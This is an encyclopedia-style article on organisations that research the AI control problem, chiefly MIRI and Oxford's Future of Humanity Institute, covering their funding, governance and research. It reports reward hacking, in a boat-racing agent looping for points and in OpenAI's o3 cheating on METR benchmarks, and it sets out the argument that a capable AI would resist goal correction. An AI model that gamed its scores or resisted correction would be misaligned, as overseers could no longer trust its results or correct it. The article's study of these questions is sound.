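# Research on the AI control problem in private institutes and university departments

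## The control problem and the kinds of organisation that study it

The control problem is the question of how people can keep control of artificial intelligence (AI) systems that match or exceed human ability. It is part of AI safety, the field concerned with preventing harm from AI systems, and it overlaps with alignment, the task of making a system pursue what its designers or users intend. For most of the period since 2000, the people working full time on the control problem were in small organisations: charities with their own boards, institutes attached to university faculties, and centres that professors set up inside their departments. A few private donors paid for most of these organisations, and companies and governments became involved later.

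The worry that machines might escape human control is older than the organisations that study it. Alan Turing said in a 1951 radio talk that people should at some stage "expect the machines to take control". Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, wrote in 1960 that anyone who relies on a machine they cannot effectively interrupt should first be sure that its goal is "the purpose which we really desire". An essay for BBVA OpenMind links this warning to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

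The usual definition of the control problem comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) calls it "the problem of how to control what the superintelligence would do". Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many general fields. Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, sets out the argument behind the problem before disputing it. The argument runs that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a very able machine need not share human aims. Even a goal that sounds harmless can have a ruinous solution. For example, a machine told to "make us smile" might paralyse people's faces into permanent grins. Such a machine would have reason to gather resources and remove anyone likely to interfere, and once it was cleverer than its makers it would resist having its goal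 rewritten. People therefore need the means of control before the machine exists. John Danaher, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), treats the control problem as an unusual case of what economists call a principal–agent problem, in which one party acts on another's behalf and may not do what the other wants.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, traces the problem further back, to how engineers build AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he describes the usual method, which he calls the standard model, in which people write down an objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. Outside settings such as chess, people can seldom write the objective down completely and correctly, and the omissions matter more as the machine grows more capable. Russell's example is the algorithm that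 picks posts for a social media feed. Its objective is clicks, and one way to get more of them is to change users so that their clicks become easier to predict. Russell's evidence for this is a 2019 *Wired* article that he co-wrote, so it is better taken as an illustration than a finding. He proposes building machines that stay uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them.

A boat-racing game gives a clearer example. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) first described it, and DeepMind (2020) explained the mechanism. The designers wanted a program to finish the race as quickly as possible. To help it learn, they also rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the track. The program drove in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly, and did not finish the race. Circling was the best way to earn the reward as written, so nothing had malfunctioned. Such helper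 rewards are safe if they are "potential-based", meaning that each move earns only the change in a fixed score assigned to the boat's position. A boat that loops back to where it started then earns nothing for the loop, ignoring any discount for delay.

Far more capable systems still do this. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, an institute that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, describes how OpenAI's o3 model got scores by cheating. The model cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large set of mostly software tasks. On one task in RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, it eventually cheated in every run. The rate across RE-Bench was more than 43 times the HCAST rate, perhaps because the model could read the whole scoring function there, though METR acknowledges that harder tasks or different surrounding software might explain the gap.

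These results bear on Agar's objection. Agar accepted that nobody had solved the control problem but compared it to making longer-range car batteries, an unsolved problem with a visible route to a solution. The argument was that machines would gain the ability to plan and act only gradually, and that this would protect people. Agar's example of a "clumsy agent" was IBM's Watson, which could name Christchurch in a quiz but could not plan a trip there. Agency has developed gradually, but METR's findings are awkward for the rest of the argument, because models that can carry out long programming tasks use some of that ability to cheat on the tests. Still, testers caught this cheating, and it is a long way from a machine escaping control.

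### Who employs, who pays, who decides

Five kinds of organisation study the control problem. An independent institute has its own legal identity and board and is not part of any university, company or government; the oldest is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. A university institute, such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), has its own director and funds, but the university employs its staff and one of its faculties administers it. A faculty-led centre, such as Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, forms within a teaching department around tenured professors and their doctoral students. Frontier companies, which train the most capable models, have their own safety teams, and some governments have run institutes since 2023.

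| Form | Employer | Who approves hires | Who holds the money | Who judges the work | Who can close it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent institute | The institute | Its director, under the board | The institute | Board and donors; journals if staff submit to them | The board |
| University institute | The university | The faculty, on the director's proposal | The university, in the institute's name | Peer reviewers, the faculty, donors at renewal | The faculty or university |
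| Faculty-led centre | The university | The department for professors; professors for most other researchers | The university, at the professors' direction | Peer reviewers, tenure and thesis committees | The university, or the professors by leaving |
| Company safety team | The company | Managers | The company | Managers; outside readers if the team publishes | Executives |
| Government institute | The state | Officials, under public hiring rules | The treasury | Ministers, legislators, auditors | Ministers or the legislature |

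Lack of money can end any of the five. But an independent institute with a year's budget in the bank can carry on whatever outsiders think of it, whereas a university institute with the same sum may be unable to hire, because the faculty has to approve the post. FHI, which closed in 2024, is the test case for how much this matters.

A company team works closest to the newest models and has the least protection from its employer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that people there who focused on safety and preparedness were "being increasingly marginalized", and that the boardroom dispute of November 2023, in which three safety-focused directors lost their seats, had "sealed the deal". This is one person's account, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Whether or not he was right, the decision about these staff lay with executives. Government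 institutes are exposed to changes of administration. The US AI Safety Institute, set up in 2023, is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### Contracts, overheads and charity law

A tenured professor holds a permanent post that an American university can end only for serious cause, such as misconduct or a financial emergency. Candidates typically work for about six years before colleagues and outside experts decide whether their publications merit tenure. Tenure lets a professor take up an unpopular subject, but it does little for junior researchers who want to do the same before they have it. British universities no longer grant tenure in this sense, though their established lecturers and professors hold open-ended posts. Most researchers at university institutes have neither tenure nor an open-ended post, and work on fixed-term contracts, often of two or three years, that end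 when the grant runs out.

Universities also keep part of each grant for overheads such as buildings, libraries, payroll and lawyers. Large American research universities negotiate a rate with the federal government, commonly between 50% and 70%, and charge it on most of the direct costs of research. At a rate of 60%, work that costs $100,000 needs a grant of about $160,000, and the university keeps $60,000 of it, or 37.5%. Private foundations often cap the rate at 10% or 15%. Their money then funds more research, but the university has to cover the remaining overheads from other sources. An independent institute also has to pay for offices and accountants, but it can choose its own.

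The terms of a grant matter as much as its size. A project grant pays for a specified piece of work, and the recipient must account for the money. An unrestricted grant can be spent on any part of the recipient's mission, including rent, reserves or an unforeseen change of research direction. Timing also matters. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a survey of budgets, allowed for a delay in academic projects because money usually took several months to pass through university administration. It noted that any delay in hiring would hold back spending at the new university centres, and that a round of academic grants was due to end in 2018, which might create a "funding cliff".

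Most American independent institutes are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. They pay no tax on income from their charitable work, their donors can deduct gifts, and nobody may take a profit out. They may lobby only within limits and may not support candidates for office. Each year they file a public return, Form 990, which shows income, assets and the highest salaries. Outsiders can therefore follow an independent institute's money more easily than a university institute's, which is combined with the rest of the university's money in its accounts.

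An institute's status under charity law also depends on how widely its support is spread. To qualify as a public charity by the usual route, it must draw about a third of its support over five years from the public. Gifts from any one individual, company or private foundation count towards that third only up to 2% of total support. An institute with a single large patron can fail this test and fall under the stricter rules for private foundations. Universities are exempt from the test because they are schools.

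### The size of the field

MIRI and FHI did almost all the work in 2014 and together spent $1.75 million, according to *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*. Total spending rose to $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, by which time more than 50 organisations had some kind of programme. The survey covered people who saw themselves, or whom others in the field saw, as working to reduce the risk from superintelligence. It left out computer scientists who studied software verification for other reasons. Spending grew faster than the amount of work did. The survey estimated that a company researcher cost $300,000 a year, and that someone who left a lightly funded non-profit for OpenAI would appear to cost about ten times as much as before.

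Later estimates count people in full-time equivalents (two half-time researchers make one). In one estimate, about 300 worked in technical research and 100 in other work, such as policy and advocacy, in 2022. By 2025 the figures were about 600 and 500. The compiler searched for organisations, looked at their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and then made an intuitive guess for each. Some of the apparent growth comes from a longer list of organisations. The 2025 technical list had 68 active organisations and 620 full-time equivalents. Roughly 130 of those were in university groups, 90 in frontier companies and 50 in the British government's institute; most of the rest were in independent non-profits, training programmes and start-ups.

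A count like this, which starts from organisations that describe their work as AI safety, is most likely to miss academics. A professor who studies the reliability of language models alongside three other subjects belongs to no such organisation. A member of Russell's centre objected that it had about 18 technical researchers, not the 10 listed, and that the list omitted many Chinese groups. The list also overcounted in places. It gave 25 for Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a researcher there thought perhaps only a quarter of the centre's work was relevant.

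PublPublication counts give some idea of what the headcount leaves out. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, puts safety at only about 2% of all AI research, but the AI literature is very large. ETO counts 646 safety articles from Carnegie Mellon University between 2019 and 2024, 588 from Tsinghua University in Beijing and 412 from Berkeley. The ten organisations with the most articles are seven universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and two companies; none is an independent institute. ETO defines safety broadly, so many of these articles have little to do with machines more capable than people.

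The share has risen quickly since. *Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026, with Serena Oduro) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences, and found that safety rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Silva, a critic of the field, also reports that only 11% of safety papers mention harms that affect society directly, against 78% of papers on AI ethics. A separate classification of three large machine-learning conferences found 9 safety papers in 2019 and 999 in 2026, with one of the 2026 conferences still to come. Five of the 9 papers from 2019 had a traceable link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text the compilers could retrieve. Even allowing for missed links, most of the growth is coming from people who would not be found through a list of safety organisations.

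Nobody seems to have published a full headcount of the field for 2026. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, wrote in March that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of that column, gives the figure as about 373 of more than 11,000 staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, including some 200 at OpenAI. The 2025 count listed 25 at OpenAI, technical and policy staff together. The two counts probably used different definitions of a safety job, since hiring can hardly explain an eightfold difference in six months. Any total for the field therefore depends on the definition used.

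Headcounts therefore understate how much of the work universities do, but public money does not necessarily pay for it. In 2016 most funding for academic technical research on AI safety came through the Future of Life Institute, a private charity, which also passed money from Elon Musk and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy to a research centre at FHI. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 safety papers at the three conferences between 2019 and 2026, at least ten times as many as any other philanthropic funder. That is only about one paper in twenty, so private donors do not pay for academic safety research as a whole. They provide a much larger share of the funding at centres devoted to the control problem. The distinction between private and university research therefore combines two questions, who pays and who governs. A professor's centre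 can depend on the same donor as an independent institute but answer to quite different people.

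## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute: research outside the university

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in July 2000 to build a superhuman machine. They called it the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, after the hypothetical moment when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence. As MIRI recounted in January 2024, the founders wanted to reach that moment as quickly as possible because they assumed that a being more intelligent than people would also be more moral. When Yudkowsky looked into how to give such a machine good goals, he decided that this assumption was "completely wrong", and around 2003 the institute turned to what researchers now call the alignment problem.

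The turn was probably less sudden than that. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists a long paper by Yudkowsky from 2001, *Creating Friendly AI*. In the same year the institute began work on Flare, a programming language for AI development, which it cancelled in 2003. For about two years it was working both on how to build AI and on how to make it safe. Yudkowsky had no university degree, and probably no university department would have employed him in 2000 to do either.

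The institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005. That winter PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel offered to match up to $100,000 of other people's gifts, and he remained an important donor for years. Until 2012 the institute did more persuading than research. It ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, and Yudkowsky wrote hundreds of essays on clear thinking that drew a community of readers, some of whom later became its staff and donors. The institute sold the conference in 2012, and in 2013 it took its present name and made mathematical research its main work. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists twelve donors who have given at least $500,000 since 2000. They include Thiel's foundation, Skype developer Jaan Tallinn, and five cryptocurrency investors or developers, one of whom is Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin.

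### Agent foundations and logical uncertainty

The institute called its new subject agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner or decision-maker would work, as groundwork for controlling AI. Nate Soares, who directed the institute from 2015 to 2023, wrote in *2018 Update* (2018) that the purpose was to clear up confusion about basic ideas such as "optimization", so that engineers would later see the problem clearly. He called this "deconfusion", and did not expect the results to tell anyone how to build a safe system.

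The best-known result concerns logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but has not had time to work out. An outside reviewer gives an example in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). Nobody knows the 10^100th decimal digit of π, so a sensible person would put the chance that it is a 7 at about one in ten. But the ordinary rules of probability rule out this answer. The definition of π determines the digit, so the axioms of arithmetic either imply or contradict the statement "the digit is 7". Anyone who is certain of the axioms, and whose probabilities are consistent with logic, must therefore already give the statement a probability of exactly 1 or 0. Standard theory describes a reasoner who has finished every possible calculation, which no real machine can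 do.

Scott Garrabrant's team at the institute proposed a way round this in *Logical Induction* (2016). A shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), is easier to follow. It treats every mathematical statement as a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for a statement on a given day is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. A separate process keeps proving theorems, so some shares eventually pay out. The reasoner counts as a "logical inductor" if no trader can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited sum. The traders are computer programs that must choose their trades reasonably fast (in polynomial time).

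Suppose the reasoner prices "this digit is 7" at 50 cents for one distant digit of π after another, and a trader sells a share in each. If the digits continue to behave as though they were random, the trader pays out $1 on about one share in ten, or 10 cents a share on average, and keeps the other 40 cents. With bets small enough to survive bad luck, its profits grow without limit. A reasoner that meets the criterion must therefore bring its price down towards 10 cents. The prices of the ten statements that a single digit is 0 to 9 must also approach a total of $1. If they add up to $1.20, a trader can sell one share of each, pay out $1 on the one true statement and keep 20 cents at no risk. The criterion thus requires the reasoner to learn both statistical patterns and logical relations between statements. *Logical Induction* gives an algorithm that meets the criterion, and shows that such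 a reasoner can also hold accurate beliefs about its own beliefs without falling into the usual paradoxes of self-reference.

All of this holds only in the long run, and the criterion does not determine how good the price will be on any particular day. Soares was clear that the institute was not looking for a practical algorithm. He thought the result mattered because a capable machine will have to reason about computations it cannot finish, including those of its own program. He doubted people could make such reasoning reliable without a theory of it.

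### Why the work had no department

In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016), Soares wrote that he did this research in a charity because the problems were often "an awkward fit for academia". The institute deliberately picked questions that did not suit the established methods of computer science, hoping that some would prove easy as well as neglected. In *2018 Update*, he also complained that no AI journal or conference would take a paper whose main point was that its authors had become less confused. An outside survey, *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, likewise described the institute's mathematics as "unlikely to be produced by academics".

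The reviews only partly support this. One reviewer was working on a related subject, how to decide well with limited computing time, and called it a hot topic in cognitive science. Another pointed to existing work on proof complexity that the institute had not cited. The institute also published in academic venues when a result fitted. At a 2015 conference on theorem proving, Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar presented a system that can check proofs about programs that themselves check proofs, to any depth chosen in advance. A program might one day use something like it to vet a new version of itself before installing it. The outside reviewer of that paper guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project. The reviewer thought universities could train a few more each year but mostly put those resources into "more fashionable topics". So the skills and some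 of the questions existed in universities, but there was no department that would pay people to work on those questions full time because of what they might mean for AI.

### The 2016 assessment

When Open Philanthropy considered a grant to the institute in 2016, it found the work hard to judge and organised its own version of peer review. It asked the institute for five of its best recent papers or results, preferably by newer staff. Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) divided the written papers among themselves. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student also reviewed papers anonymously. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. Only Dewey and Christiano assessed logical induction, because the institute had not yet written it up and wanted it kept confidential.

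Reviewers found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", although they admired the theorem-proving paper. Open Philanthropy compared all of it to what a bright graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. The advisers generally did not think that solving the agenda's problems was crucial to making AI safe, and they agreed strongly that doing so was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy also worried that the institute had little contact with universities and almost no practical experience of machine learning, and thought that its undiplomatic communication had put some mainstream researchers off the subject.

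"Inductive Coherence", one of two forerunners of logical induction, describes a method whose running time grows doubly exponentially, and one professor could not see why its guarantees were the right ones to want. An adviser objected that a machine could satisfy the paper's definition and still be certain of something false, as long as it would correct itself with more computing time. This objection seems more serious for safety, because people are affected by what a machine does before it has finished computing. A reviewer of the other forerunner found gaps in a central proof, and the institute filled them with a clarification.

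Open Philanthropy gave the institute $500,000 for a year. It had considered $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but decided against it because of the reviews. Its reasons for giving anything had little to do with the papers. It thought its assessment might be wrong, because few people were qualified to judge the work. The institute had been writing in depth about how to give machines the right values since 2001, when hardly anyone else was, and had helped start other useful projects and careers. The institute's staff had also put a lot of time into the review.

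MIRI (2016) told its supporters that the reviews were "generally negative" and that the criticisms were mostly reasonable. Soares replied point by point and published the forecasts he had made beforehand. He had given "Inductive Coherence" a 20% chance of impressing outside reviewers, and the other forerunner 8%. He wrote that neither paper was very interesting alone. One paper's method respected the logical relations between statements and the other's learned statistical patterns, but the simplest ways to do these two things turned out to be incompatible. Working out how to combine them had led to logical induction. He attributed the remaining disagreement to his beliefs that advanced AI would be very hard to make safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and that basic research could change which kind of AI came first.

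Soares's forecasts were good, but Open Philanthropy noted that the institute had expected reviewers to be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. If that was right, the bad reviews were weak evidence against the research, but it is unclear what would have counted as strong evidence.

*Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* reports that Open Philanthropy increased its support because one machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation reviewed logical induction very positively. It gave $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half the institute's budget, although its advisers were still sceptical on balance. Open Philanthropy added $2.65 million over two years in 2019, seeing the pros and cons much as before, and *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records a further $7.7 million over two years in 2020.

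### Private research and its failure

By then most of the money was going to different research. In 2017 the institute had started a second programme alongside agent foundations to replace gradient descent, the method by which neural networks learn through a great many small corrections. The staff hoped to find another general way of producing capable systems, one that people could understand from the start. They hired engineers, wrote much of their code in the programming language Haskell and built software to test their intuitions. Hardly anyone outside the institute knows more than this, because in 2018 it made its research "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside unless someone specifically decided to release them.

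Soares had several reasons for keeping research private. Writing for outsiders took time, and he thought that few of them would gain much from half-formed ideas. He also worried that a better theory of safe AI might help people to build dangerous AI. Some advances carry no such risk. Interval arithmetic, for example, tracks the rounding error in a calculation without making the calculation faster. But probability theory became part of the basis of machine learning, although nobody developed it to recognise pictures. Soares could not tell in advance which of the two a new idea would resemble. Researchers who shared this worry were avoiding whole areas of thought. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that the discussions would stay private.

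He acknowledged that the institute would find it harder to recruit, raise money and get scientific criticism from outside, and he expected it to bear most of these disadvantages "in full". He did not list the risk that, with fewer outsiders to object, the institute might take longer to notice that the research was going badly.

In December 2019 the institute still reported "steady progress" on the project, though with disappointing concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory behind it was wrong. Some of the staff left and others tried to rescue parts of the work. The institute spent about $7.7 million in 2020, the most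 it spent in any year from 2019 to 2024.

This verdict applied only to the 2017 programme, and work on agent foundations continued on a smaller scale. The institute also kept most of its other research private, but published some of it. In 2020, Garrabrant published a new way of modelling the boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel worked on reasoners whose hypotheses do not include the true state of the world. Also in 2020, the *Journal of Applied Logics* published a paper that had been one of the unfinished drafts in the 2016 assessment and had sharply divided the reviewers.

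### From mathematics to campaigning

The institute spent the next two years looking for a better plan and did not find a technical one. In 2023 it gave up on the idea that research would be ready in time. Some of the staff were surprised by how capable OpenAI's GPT-4 was and, after years of addressing mainly technical people, by how seriously the public and politicians took warnings about extinction. In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, the new chief executive, wrote that the top priority was now public communication and policy, with the aim of an international agreement to halt work on the most advanced AI. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) repeated this. One member of staff dissented in a footnote to the January statement, arguing that research remained the institute's real strength and that technical work on safety standards would do more to persuade regulators and companies.

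MIRI's *Financial Statements* for 2025, which the auditors signed in July 2026, show how far the money has followed.

| $ million | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 3.25 | 1.76 |
| Outreach | 1.76 | 3.80 |
| Management and fundraising | 1.47 | 2.09 |
| **Total spending** | **6.48** | **7.66** |
| Gifts and grants | 0.60 | 2.29 |
| Investment income | 1.42 | 1.79 |
| Other income | 0.05 | 0.50 |
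| **Total income** | **2.07** | **4.58** |
| Net assets at year end | 15.24 | 12.37 |

Spending on advertising rose from $250 to about $350,000, no doubt largely because of the book that Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025. The research figure makes the mathematical work look larger than it is, because the institute counts most of its governance work, such as studies of how to monitor computer chips, as research. MIRI (2025) described its remaining technical work on alignment as "a small amount".

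New gifts and grants covered only 9% of spending in 2024 and 30% in 2025. The rest came mainly from reserves built up from large gifts in 2020 and 2021, at the end of the failed programme. The institute was cutting back and could not use all the money, so it put most of the surplus into shares and bonds. In December 2024 MIRI said it still had two years of reserves, about $16 million, partly because of a good year on the stock market. In 2025 it sold $5.7 million of investments, bought $1.0 million of new ones and used the difference to cover its running costs. Donor restrictions on $6.4 million also ended that year, which brought in no new money but left the institute free to spend almost all its remaining funds as it chose.

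The institute did not know whether the donors who had funded its mathematics would also fund a campaign. In December 2025 it held its first fundraiser in six years, asking for $6 million to bring its reserves back up to two years of spending. It sought $4.4 million from donors and $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker that had promised to match the first gifts. The fund gave the full $1.6 million, but donors gave only just over $1.8 million. The total of $3.4 million is more than all the gifts and grants in the 2025 accounts, so at least $1.1 million of it must belong to another year. At the end of 2025 the institute held $11.5 million in cash and investments, enough for about 17 months at its expected 2026 spending of $8 million.

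The shortfall is some evidence of what donors think of the new strategy, but the evidence is not very clear. Six years without an appeal had given supporters time to drift away, and many more organisations were asking for the same money. When MIRI posted the appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to give as usefully as possible, one reader asked why a donor should choose it over the others. Another anonymous cryptocurrency investor has since joined the list of donors who have given at least $500,000. MIRI has continued in the same direction in 2026, and now runs a news channel about AI and writes memos for policymakers.

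### Early start, late correction

The institute defends itself by saying that it should have no attachment to its strategies. Bourgon wrote in January 2024 that whenever one of its old ideas proved mistaken, the institute should "ditch the failed belief/strategy and move on". It has done so, switching from building AI to making AI safe, from conferences to mathematics, and from mathematics to politics. No faculty had to approve these changes. A university institute could hardly have turned itself into a campaign within a year or two, even if it had the money.

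The case for the institute's early start is even stronger because its critics also make it. Open Philanthropy remained "unconvinced" of the research's value after a great deal of effort, but still credited the institute with defining the problem more clearly years before others took it up. A researcher whose tenure depended on colleagues' judgement would have been unwise to try the same thing in 2001.

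It is harder to settle whether the institute was slow to see that its research was failing. Four years is about the length of a doctorate, and not long for a speculative project. Soares and Yudkowsky also announced the failure themselves, when they could have let the programme end quietly. But the advisers' 2016 warning about deep learning applied just as well to the research that followed, and the institute responded by committing more heavily to an alternative to deep learning. The institute did get outside criticism, at least at first, but the critics had no power to stop the work, and the main funder published the criticism and then increased its grants.

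Ordinary peer review might not have helped the institute much. Most of the 2016 reviewers would have rejected the work that led to logical induction, a result that the researcher whose opinion swayed Open Philanthropy thought highly of. Non-disclosure did more damage than independence, since an independent institute can publish and invite criticism, as this one had done two years before it adopted non-disclosure. Few outsiders have seen the technical details of the 2017 programme, so most cannot tell which of Soares's three explanations for its failure is right. Anyone who wants to look for an alternative to gradient descent may have to repeat the work to find out.

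## The Future of Humanity Institute: nineteen years inside an Oxford faculty

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) studied many of the same questions as MIRI, but it depended on the University of Oxford to hire researchers, accept grants and renew contracts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 with three years of funding, and it lasted nineteen years. Nearly everything outsiders know about it comes from people who worked there. Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist who joined in January 2006 and stayed until the end, wrote its official history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), which he admits is neither unbiased nor complete. The journalist Tom Ough interviewed Bostrom and many of his colleagues, and *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025) reports more criticism of the institute, some of it from former members.

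### A three-year gift

In the early 2000s James Martin, a computing entrepreneur who wrote books about the future, was planning to fund research at Oxford. Bostrom, then a postdoctoral fellow in the Faculty of Philosophy, heard about this from Julian Savulescu, a philosopher who shared his interest in human enhancement, the use of technology to improve human abilities. Bostrom put his case to the university's fundraisers. According to FHI legend, the university seated him next to Martin at a dinner for donors, but Bostrom told Ough that he could no longer remember which dinner happened when. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history, and a small part of it paid for FHI.

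The institute's subject did not obviously belong to philosophy, but it seems to have ended up in that faculty because Bostrom already worked there and the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which dated from 2003, was a natural partner. FHI developed inside and alongside the Uehiro Centre, and the two shared an office building until 2021. From the beginning, the faculty administered the institute while Martin's money came through a separate part of the university, now called the Oxford Martin School, which worked across faculties and wanted research that could affect policy.

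This affected who could work at FHI. In a personal essay, *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), Sandberg recalls that the philosophers who interviewed him for his job seemed impressed by his range of knowledge and his ability to design websites. Appointment panels included faculty members from outside FHI, so candidates had to look respectable to people who did not share its interests. Sandberg writes that it was nearly impossible to hire a senior researcher whose home discipline belonged to another faculty.

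### What the early funders wanted

FHI's first large project had little to do with AI. From 2006 to 2008 the European Union paid for ENHANCE, a study of the ethics of human enhancement, and the Oxford team worked on the part about improving people's thinking. The staff produced the required "deliverables" and tried to protect some time for the questions they cared about more. With only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and chapters, and five books between November 2005 and July 2007. The grants required some of this work. One member complained online that FHI had too little unrestricted money and had to "chase academic funding pots", and feared that private donors would then hold the less relevant work against it.

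The insurer Amlin, which paid FHI £900,000 between 2013 and 2016, had a more specific problem. Insurers rely on the same few computer models to estimate their losses from catastrophes. If one is wrong, many companies will have set aside too little money for the same disaster and could fail together. FHI and Amlin produced a scoring system for this danger in 2015. Sandberg considers the research useful but "not a natural fit", and another Oxford group took it over. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (November 2024) describes the research as an obligation that came with the money, although Sandberg found it fascinating.

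The institute did have time for its main interest, existential risk, the danger that humanity will die out or permanently lose its potential. In 2008 it held a conference on global catastrophes, where MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky spoke. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, but the chapter on AI grew until it took over the project. A study group at FHI discussed his drafts and wrote its own papers. In January 2011 FHI circulated an early manuscript at its first conference on AI, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind gave a talk. It then hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012. Dewey later assessed MIRI's research for Open Philanthropy.

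The result was *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that gave the control problem its usual definition. The owl on its cover comes from a fable Bostrom wrote for the book, in which some sparrows decide to find an owl's egg and raise the owl to help them build their nests. One sparrow objects that they should first work out how to tame an owl, but the others do not listen, and Bostrom leaves the story unfinished. The book became a bestseller, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it in public. Sam Altman, who went on to run OpenAI, wrote that it was the best thing he had seen on the subject. Ough suggests that it may also have made people like Altman more aware of how powerful AI could be, which would make its effect on safety hard to judge.

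### Research on control

FHI's researchers tried several approaches to the control problem. In 2012 Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined the "oracle", a machine that its makers isolate from the world and use only to answer questions. Armstrong had already explored ways of making a machine indifferent to particular facts, so that it would have no reason to interfere with them. Others worked on inferring people's values from their behaviour and on having a person step in while a program was still learning.

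Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, disagreed with much of this from inside the institute. In 2019 he argued that most uses of advanced AI do not need a single agent with goals of its own. He thought a collection of separate services, each doing a limited job, could bring many of the same benefits with fewer of the risks, and was closer to what companies would want to build. As he expected, companies offer many systems rather than one, but they have also built agents that work through long tasks by themselves.

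Some of the institute's best-known ideas concern people more than machines. Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Thomas Douglas described the "unilateralist's curse", which applies whenever any one member of a group can act on behalf of everyone. Suppose five laboratories each discover something too dangerous to publish, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵), although every laboratory means well and is usually right. With twenty laboratories, the chance rises to 88%. The three recommended that people in this position defer to the group or, preferably, build institutions for deciding together.

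Carla Cremer, once a research scholar at FHI, told Ough that a good part of its research was "of low quality". She objected that it treated dangers such as AI and pandemics separately, when the same institutions and incentives may produce several of them. Seth Baum, who works on catastrophic risk at another institute, thought FHI's picture of a single runaway machine was outdated, but credited it with backing up its public prominence with serious research. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, Sandberg concedes that the staff came to share a view of the world that needed more constant challenge. Belonging to a university evidently did not prevent this weakness, which one might expect in an isolated charity.

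### Sudden wealth

FHI's main income before 2017 was about £4.2 million over more than ten years. The Martin School provided about 60% of it, and Amlin and private donors each gave about 20%.

| Funder | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| Martin School, programme on future technology | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
| Amlin | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
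| Private donors | Before 2016 | £0.76 million |
| Future of Life Institute, grants to FHI researchers | 2015 | $1.8 million |
| European Research Council | By 2017 | €2 million |
| Open Philanthropy, general support | 2017 | £1.6 million |
| Open Philanthropy, several programmes | 2018 | Up to £13.4 million |
| Open Philanthropy, research scholars | 2021 | $3.1 million |

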